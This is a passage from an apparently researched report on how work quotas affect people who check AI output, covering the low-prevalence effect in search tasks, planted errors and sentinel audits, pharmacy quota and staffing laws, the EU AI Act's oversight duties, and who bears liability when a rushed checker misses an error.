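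The five-minute limit makes this experiment the closest of the three to work under a quota. People with the targeted bonus found the task more demanding and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying the averages gives about 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 under standard pay and 17 with the flat bonus. A manager who counted correct answers would therefore choose the flat bonus, which people gamed most.

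All three experiments used an AI that was often wrong. In the maze study, about a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so checking one could earn an average of 12 cents at the higher rate. If 1% had been wrong, each check would have earned an average of half a cent. This drop is a small example of the contracting paradox.

### Searching for rare targets

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly with search tasks. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for targets in simulated baggage. Cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later studies have often found the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes miss rates rising from 10% to 30% or 40% as targets became rarer. Trained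 radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them and also raise fewer false alarms. They become less willing to report a target and give up the search sooner. Money can offset some of this. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a higher reward than common ones, although rarity had a larger effect than reward.

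Wolfe's group tried seven other remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced delays before answering. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find rare ones. The researchers had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. The T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. In another block, they added 50 displays with feedback. Half of the students saw these together in the middle of the block, with a T in every second one. The other half saw them scattered throughout, always with a T. Both methods helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also spent about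 8% longer on displays without a target.

In further experiments, students looked for either a T or an O. Planting mostly Ts helped them much less with finding Os than with finding Ts. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the targets planted most often, but didn't inspect more items. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, with feedback contributing little. A pharmacy that plants only wrong pills may therefore not make anyone better at noticing wrong doses.

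Feedback on ordinary items can even lead people to miss more errors. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the low-prevalence effect was stronger, or appeared only, when people got feedback on every decision. People who are repeatedly told that nothing was there probably learn to expect nothing. Giving feedback only on planted errors avoids this.

The main obstacle to using these results at work is the number of targets that would have to be planted. The scattered targets raised the overall share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Screening mammography in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Reaching 25% there would mean adding about 330 examinations with planted cancers to every 1,000 real ones, which is a third more to read. Even the 10% that counted as rare in the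 laboratory is nearly 30 times the rate in screening.

An employer might catch more errors by adding a second reader than by spending the time on planted errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets ("catch trials") did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Planted targets may still be useful, since double screening is a demanding standard and many checkers work alone.

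### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports have used planted errors for years. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, a message reveals that it was fake. Many countries require the system. Airports also assess each screener by the share of fake threats they find. Under European Union rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

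The system works only if the fake threats look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

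Screeners at that airport normally found 88% of the fake threats. If they found every unrealistic one, they missed about 18% of the realistic ones, compared with the 12% miss rate that the airport would record. Nobody measured this directly, but the threat tended to be easier to see in the unrealistic images of bags.

There is little evidence on whether projection helps screeners find real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that it could, because feedback improves motivation and performance in other settings. Becker and colleagues also say a direct benefit is possible. But neither study compared screeners who had the system with screeners who didn't. Real weapons are too rare for such a comparison, so an airport would have to send people through with concealed dummy weapons and compare how many screeners found with projection on and off.

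High scores on fake threats also don't guarantee good results elsewhere. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different test, so comparing the two doesn't show how much scores on fake threats overstate screeners' accuracy, but it is a good reason to check those scores against other tests.

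### Sentinel audits

Planted errors could also solve the problem with accuracy bonuses. Yin and colleagues propose "sentinel" tasks, in which the employer deliberately shows the checker a wrong AI output and pays a bonus if the checker corrects it. Ordinary test questions with known answers don't solve the problem, because a good AI gets most of them right.

In their model, a checker keeps adding effort until:

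share of planted items × value of the bonus × extra chance of catching an error = cost of the extra effort

The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in the equation, so the incentive doesn't shrink as the AI improves.

The earlier checker needs 20 cents per item to make careful checking worthwhile and then catches 90% of errors. If 2% of items contain planted errors, a careful checker earns a bonus on 1.8% of items, so the bonus must be at least 20 cents ÷ 0.018, or $11.11. This costs the employer an average of 20 cents per item, whether the AI makes errors on 1% of items or 0.01%.

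The model does not account for false alarms. A pharmacist who only accepts or rejects vials could collect every bonus by rejecting all of them. An employer would need to deduct something for each correct item rejected, or require the checker to explain what is wrong.

The proposal also hasn't been tested on people. Yin and colleagues simulated checkers who respond to pay as the model assumes. Their method still did better than the alternatives when the simulated checkers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as expected, but a simulation can't show whether real checkers would find new ways to collect the bonus, as the people identifying photographs did.

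### Telling a 5% miss rate from a 15% one

Planted errors are useful even without a bonus, because they let an employer measure misses directly. Suppose an employer considers a 5% miss rate acceptable and wants to identify checkers who miss 15%. The table shows how often different rules would flag each kind of checker:

| Planted errors | Flag a checker who misses | Flagged if the true miss rate is 5% | Flagged if it is 15% |
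|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 or more | 8% | 60% |
| 52 | 6 or more | 4% | 81% |
| 100 | 10 or more | 3% | 94% |

Each checker must see at least 52 planted errors for the rule to wrongly flag no more than 5% of good checkers and catch at least 80% of poor ones. If one slide in 100 contains a planted error, a screener who reviews 100 slides a day would need 52 working days to see that many. Among 50 good screeners, the rule would still flag about two by chance.

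An employer can clear a checker sooner if the checker has caught every planted error. Lijo's formula for how many faultless AI drafts an auditor must see before trusting the AI also applies to checkers. If a checker catches 19 planted errors in a row, the employer can rule out a miss rate above 15% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 catches in a row. But a checker who misses 5% of errors has only a 38% chance of catching 19 in a row.

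An employer can test whether a quota is too high more easily than it can judge one person, because it can pool everyone's results. Telling a 5% miss rate at one pace from 15% at another takes about 140 planted errors at each pace, by the usual statistical standards. Twenty screeners who each review 100 slides a day, with a planted error in one slide per 100, would see 140 planted errors in seven days at one pace. The employer should collect more than this, because one careless screener or one very difficult slide can distort the totals. Even so, a large pharmacy chain or laboratory could test its own quota within weeks.

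### Objections to planting errors

Checkers may learn to recognise the planted errors, as some airport screeners do. In the model by Yin and colleagues, a checker's financial incentive to examine an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to be a test. Some suspicion is harmless, but a checker who can always spot the tests has no financial reason to examine anything else. Yin and colleagues recommend reusing real AI mistakes that somebody later corrected. They add that a planted error can be easier to fix than a real one, as long as finding it takes the same careful reading.

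Reusing real mistakes is probably the best approach, though a newer AI may make different ones. A pharmacy using the Michigan pill-recognition model could plant photographs of the lookalike pills that the model tends to confuse. The employer also has to make sure that planted errors never go into real use. This is easy with a photograph that doesn't correspond to an actual vial, but harder with a bug in code that a colleague might merge.

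Planted errors also take time. If one item in 100 is planted, they take about five minutes of an eight-hour day, plus any time spent on feedback. If the quota counts only real items, checkers have to hurry to make up that time, so the test itself could cause misses. The employer can avoid this by counting planted items towards the quota and lowering it to allow for feedback. This would take little time away from real checking at one item in 100, but a lot at the rate in the experiment by Becker and colleagues, where one display in six was part of the intervention.

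The hardest objection to answer is that counting misses is still monitoring, which tends to raise stress without improving average performance. A planted error can also feel like a trap. But Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall, although it didn't reduce the low-prevalence effect. Counting misses could also protect careful but slow checkers whose employers already measure speed, by giving them evidence of good work.

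As with other monitoring, using the results for coaching should do less harm than using them to set pay. An employer that only wants to know whether the quota is too high doesn't need individual scores and could delete the names before anyone sees the results. Without the names, though, it couldn't tell which checkers need more training.

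## Laws on quotas and on human oversight

Few laws require anyone to find out whether a quota makes checkers miss more errors, so an employer that plants errors to test its quota usually does so by choice. Several American states restrict quotas or understaffing in pharmacies, whether or not the pharmacies use AI. Other laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require a person to oversee an AI system but mostly let the employer decide how fast that person works.

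### California's quota ban

California has barred large pharmacy chains from setting quotas since January 2022. Section 4113.7 of the state's *Business and Professions Code* defines a quota as a "fixed number or formula" that a chain uses to measure how many times an individual pharmacist or technician performs a task or provides a service. The ban covers quotas for prescriptions filled, services provided, programmes offered to patients and revenue. For example, a target of 25 prescriptions an hour for each pharmacist would be illegal.

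California's ban on quotas in chain pharmacies applies only to chains with at least 75 stores in the state, according to *New Limitations on Chain Pharmacy Quotas in California*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles. Those chains can still assess an employee's competence or quality of care without a quota, and they can use metrics that regulators require. The firm adds that they could arguably still set targets for a whole pharmacy. When only one pharmacist is on duty, such a target in practice applies to that person.

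The text doesn't mention algorithms, so it is unclear whether a target that software recalculates every hour would count as a quota. The word "formula" suggests it would, because a program that converts expected demand into a number of prescriptions per pharmacist is a formula even if the result keeps changing. A chain could argue that "fixed" describes the formula as well as the number, and that a model retrained every week isn't fixed. But chains could then escape the ban by changing their targets often, which legislators probably didn't intend. No published decision appears to settle the point.

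A bigger gap may be that the ban covers only the number of times a person does something. CVS allegedly graded pharmacists on the percentage of tasks they finished on time. A chain could also judge pharmacists by the percentage of an AI's outputs they accept, much as naviHealth judged its coordinators by how closely they kept to an algorithm's estimates. The chain could argue that neither percentage is a quota. The exception for quality of care, however, seems to let an employer plant errors and record who misses them.

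The chains told The New York Times in 2020 that their metrics were meant to improve care, and some measurement probably does help patients. A patient who waits two days for an antibiotic can also be harmed, and a chain needs to know which stores have fallen behind. But store totals are enough to show where to send more staff. Individual counts show who is working slowly, but this is a weak reason to collect them unless the chain also knows who is catching more errors. In a course for pharmacists, Gianutsos (2025) describes a chain pharmacist who said she was reprimanded for verifying prescriptions too slowly, although her extra care had caught several serious mistakes.

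### Staffing and working hours

A pharmacist without a quota may still have to check 500 prescriptions alone, so a second California law, AB 1286, gives pharmacists some control over staffing. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1286 (Haney)* (2023) lets the pharmacist in charge decide how many staff are needed to prevent fatigue and distraction. If that person is away, the pharmacist on duty can adjust staffing to the workload. Pharmacists must tell store managers about conditions that pose an immediate risk of death, illness or irreparable harm, and make sure the state board is notified if those conditions aren't fixed within 24 hours. The final law also requires chain pharmacies, with some exceptions, to have at least one clerk or technician who does only pharmacy work.

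The chains' lobby group, the California Community Pharmacy Coalition, called the minimum staffing requirement too rigid and unrealistic, and warned that the bill would reduce patients' access to pharmacies. This worry is reasonable for small stores, which may close if they can't afford another employee. Gianutsos reports that the number of American retail pharmacies fell by almost 4% between 2018 and 2023, and by 5.9% in rural areas. AB 1286 can't have caused most of that fall, which happened before the law.

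Ohio regulates staffing more tightly than quotas. The Ohio Administrative Code (2024) bans quotas only for "ancillary services" such as vaccinations and refill reminders, so it doesn't stop a chain from setting a target for prescriptions per hour. The ban could still help with checking, because a pharmacist with no target for refill calls has more time for prescriptions. Ohio's *Minimum standards for the operation of an outpatient pharmacy* requires enough staff. Pharmacists can ask for more help in writing, but the company has fourteen business days to answer, so a request may not bring help the same day.

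The package in the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Hearing Summary Report* (2024) also covered rest breaks and long delays in serving patients. In the board's consultation, 63 of the 87 respondents supported the minimum standards and 13 opposed them. One respondent doubted that the standards would mean much without the money to carry them out.

Other states limit hours instead. According to Gianutsos, Illinois allows pharmacies to require at most 12 continuous hours of work a day. A pharmacist who works at least six hours must get a 30-minute meal break and another 15-minute break, and the employer owes extra pay if it doesn't provide them. These rules should reduce fatigue, but they don't limit the pace. If an Illinois pharmacist had to fill the 552 prescriptions that Wesley Hickman says he filled alone in 13 hours at CVS, working 12 hours with both breaks would raise the pace from 42 prescriptions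 an hour to 49. Hickman worked in North Carolina, which according to Gianutsos had passed a 12-hour limit in 2007, so either nobody enforced that limit or it didn't apply to his shift.

A workload cap would limit the pace directly, as the daily slide limit does for cervical screeners. Gianutsos writes that Chicago's city council approved a limit of ten prescriptions per pharmacist-hour in 2017, but also calls the measure a proposal, and it isn't clear that it ever took effect. Such a cap would be expensive, because a pharmacy filling 14 prescriptions an hour, the estimated average in the American drug-interaction study, would need 40% more pharmacist time to comply. That study found that the odds of dispensing a potentially harmful combination rose 3% with each extra prescription per hour. If the faster pace caused that increase, the cap would lower the odds at such a pharmacy by about 11%.

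### Fines and the missing evidence on errors

California's Board of Pharmacy can punish a pharmacy for an illegal quota unless the company shows by "clear and convincing evidence" that the quota violated company policy. Under its general powers to fine chains, the board can also seek up to $100,000 per violation for certain repeated violations, and up to $150,000 for a violation that results from a written policy or that the owner expressly encouraged (*Enforcement and Compounding Committee Report*, 2025). For the repeat fines, the board must find similar violations at three or more of a chain's pharmacies within five years (California Board of Pharmacy, 2026).

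A large chain could afford a few such fines, so the likelihood of being caught matters a great deal. The opioid checklist that CVS allegedly rejected would have cost $11 million in labour, as much as about 73 fines at the higher maximum. No fine for an illegal quota appears to be public. The board was still receiving complaints about earlier staffing requirements in October 2023, which might mean that pharmacies were ignoring the rules or that staff had learned how to complain.

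Ohio has acted against understaffing. In 2024, CVS agreed to pay the state's pharmacy board about $1.5 million over conditions at its stores. Inspectors had found most of those conditions before the new rules. Under rule text in the Register of Ohio (2026), a pharmacist could take charge of two pharmacies only if neither had been disciplined under the minimum standards in the previous twelve months. That restriction could cost a chain more than a fine if it wants to share pharmacists between stores.

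No before-and-after study appears to show whether any of these pharmacy laws reduced errors. California's mandatory reports can't be used for such a comparison, because they began more than three years after the quota ban. Researchers could instead use insurance claims to count potentially harmful drug combinations before and after January 2022. They could compare Californian chains above the 75-store threshold with those below it and with chains in neighbouring states. Even then, the ban's effect would be hard to isolate, because it began during the pandemic, when pharmacies were giving millions of vaccinations, and Walgreens dropped speed as a performance measure in the same year.

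### The AI Act's human oversight duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the "necessary support".

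In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act, which include evaluating workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant isn't high-risk, so the act wouldn't require the software company in the earlier study to have anyone review its AI-written code.

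Neither article limits workload or quotas, or sets a minimum time for a check. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if people have too little time for it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists time pressure among the conditions that affect oversight, and explains that fatigue or poor working conditions can weaken it. "Necessary support" could also include enough colleagues. But Article 26 preserves the organisation's freedom to arrange its own resources, and an employer could cite that to defend its quota.

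A product's instructions could also limit how many cases a person checks each day. The AI's provider must describe the oversight measures that a system needs, and organisations must follow the instructions. If a provider set a maximum of 100 cases a day, an employer that demanded 150 would be breaking the law. American regulators already set such limits for cervical screening devices. A European provider has little commercial reason to set one voluntarily, since a rival that promised 200 cases a day would look like better value.

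The act requires more than one checker only when an AI identifies somebody from biometric data, such as an image of their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Like double reading of mammograms, this provides a second chance to catch an error, but it doesn't stop an employer from hurrying both people.

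### Clinicians who sign insurance denials

Some American states have imposed similar duties on health insurers. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can deny care as medically unnecessary in California. An AI tool used there can't base its assessment solely on data about other patients, a restriction that addresses the main complaint about nH Predict. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

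| Law | Who must check, and how | Limits on pace or workload |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who can understand, override and stop the system | None |
| AI Act, Article 26 | People with competence, training, authority and support | None stated |
| California | A licensed clinician decides whether care is necessary | Deadlines for decisions, but no minimum time |
| Arizona | A medical director reviews each denial individually | None |

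California's deadlines protect patients from delay, but they can add to the pressure on reviewers if an insurer hires too few of them. Arizona's wording would seem to rule out signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, but it would be harder to apply to a doctor who opened each file for ten seconds. To prove a violation, a regulator would need records of how long each file was open. Electronic monitoring used to speed up reviewers could also provide this evidence of inadequate review.

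State laws like these generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, where naviHealth worked. Federal rules for those plans already required a physician or another qualified professional to review a denial made on medical grounds, but they didn't restrict the target set for naviHealth's coordinators.

A less well-known federal rule bars most employer health plans and individual insurance policies from basing a claims reviewer's pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely that person is to support denials. A target for agreeing with an algorithm that recommends denials might break this rule, even if the company never called it a denial target. The rule doesn't cover Medicare Advantage. It also addresses bias rather than speed, so an insurer could still require 60 decisions an hour as long as the quota didn't favor denials.

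### Rules on managing workers by algorithm

Other laws cover software that monitors workers in any job. The AI Act classes AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so from December 2027 a person will have to oversee the system that scores the checkers. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system. Neither requirement prevents the system from setting a demanding target.

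The EU's platform-work directive goes further for people who get their work through an app or website, such as couriers and some of those who label data for AI. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decisions in a way that puts "undue pressure" on these workers or endangers their health. Platforms must also have enough people to oversee these systems, give them authority to override decisions, and not punish them for doing so. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

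Of these laws, this one comes closest to protecting both workers under quotas and people who check a machine's output. If it had covered naviHealth, a coordinator disciplined for departing from the algorithm might have had a claim. But it doesn't cover hospital pharmacists or an insurer's ordinary staff, and it sets no numerical limit for "undue pressure". In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers.

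American rules on quotas outside pharmacies mostly concern warehouses. California's warehouse law requires large employers to disclose quotas in writing, and exempts workers from any that prevent them from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. It defines a quota as a required speed or amount of work within a set time that a worker can be punished for missing. That definition would cover a changing algorithmic target better than the pharmacy ban does, because it doesn't depend on the word "fixed". However, the law protects the worker's health, so a quota that leaves time for breaks but not for careful checking would be legal.

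In 2025 California's legislature also passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it was too broad. A revised bill, SB 947, followed in 2026. Such bills would require a manager to check the software's recommendation before firing someone, and that manager could be as rushed as any other checker.

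### Ben Green's objection

The technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can also blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

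Whether he is right depends on what the reviewed algorithm is compared with. In an invented example, caseworkers wrongly refuse benefits to 2 out of every 100 applicants. An algorithm would wrongly refuse 6, and a human reviewer catches half of its errors, leaving 3. The reviewer halves the algorithm's wrongful refusals, but there are still 50% more than when caseworkers made the decisions. If lawmakers would have rejected the algorithm without a reviewer, the oversight requirement has made things worse.

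Some laws also give organisations a reason to add a nominal human reviewer. Californian privacy rules that apply from January 2027 give people new rights over important decisions made by automated technology, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. To avoid the duties that come with those rights, a business needs a reviewer who can interpret the output, looks at other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. This is a sensible definition of a real check, but it sets no minimum time for the review.

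There are still good reasons to keep human oversight. Pharmacists in the Michigan trial caught most of the misfills that the AI had approved, although they had plenty of time. A human reviewer can also listen to a patient's explanation that isn't in the data. The British public seems to want human oversight too. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that research by the Health Foundation, a charity, found people open to AI in health care as long as it has strong safeguards, including meaningful human oversight.

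Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit the plan for public approval. He doesn't propose simply removing the human overseers. The requirement for evidence suits the problem of quotas well. A law could require an employer to plant errors, measure how many its checkers catch at the pace it intends to demand, and repeat the test whenever it raises the pace or changes the AI. This would be cheaper for a chain with thousands of checkers than for a clinic with two, which might need to pool its results with other clinics.

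### When a rushed checker misses an error

Gianutsos reports that most pharmacy board investigations focus on pharmacists and not on their working conditions. In one Nevada case, two pharmacists mistakenly gave a pregnant woman misoprostol, a drug that can end a pregnancy, instead of her fertility treatment. The board fined both pharmacists and suspended their licences, and it fined their employer, a pharmacy chain, $10,000. The chain's lawyer objected that "the only allegation" against it was "that they had these pharmacists".

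The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

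A quota makes the mismatch worse. Even a diligent checker will miss errors if the pace is too fast, and punishing the checker can't prevent those errors. Only the employer can lower the quota, and only the AI's maker can reduce the number of errors that reach the checker.

British health workers use a similar phrase, "liability sink", for someone who bears legal responsibility for an AI's mistakes. *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association* (Bone, 2026) reports that Mark DasGupta of the association warned on 11 October 2026 that pharmacists risked becoming liability sinks while AI regulation is in its infancy. His warning is a prediction, but many clinicians expect the same. In a project by Shared CAIRE, clinicians and actors playing patients all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened.

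The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the British government, had recommended a month earlier that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility. It said contracts should set out each side's risk controls so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the commission's view that professionals shouldn't answer for risks they can't realistically manage. She was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation to update product liability law.

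The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October and promised a timetable by spring 2027, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) notes that the commission also wants regulators to give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people use a device in practice. But manufacturers don't set a hospital's caseloads, so contracts may be a better way to limit the pace of review. A hospital and its supplier could agree a maximum number of cases per reviewer.

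Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. The association also wants hospitals and insurers held responsible for harm caused by AI products they require. In an Alabama wrongful-death case, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors. Developers with similar contracts can use human oversight as a legal defence.

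Complete protection from liability would go too far, because a doctor with no liability has less reason to look for the AI's mistakes. The condition that doctors use the tool "as intended" preserves some of that incentive, but it could leave the doctors under the most pressure unprotected. If the instructions require a full review and the employer allows 30 seconds, a doctor who keeps to the schedule isn't using the tool as intended and might lose the protection.

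Employers usually have to pay compensation for their employees' negligence, but a suspended pharmacist can't pass the suspension on to the employer. Before disciplining anyone, a board could consider the pace of work by asking how many items the checker had to handle that day and what happened to colleagues who worked more slowly. An employer that uses electronic monitoring will probably have the answers on file.
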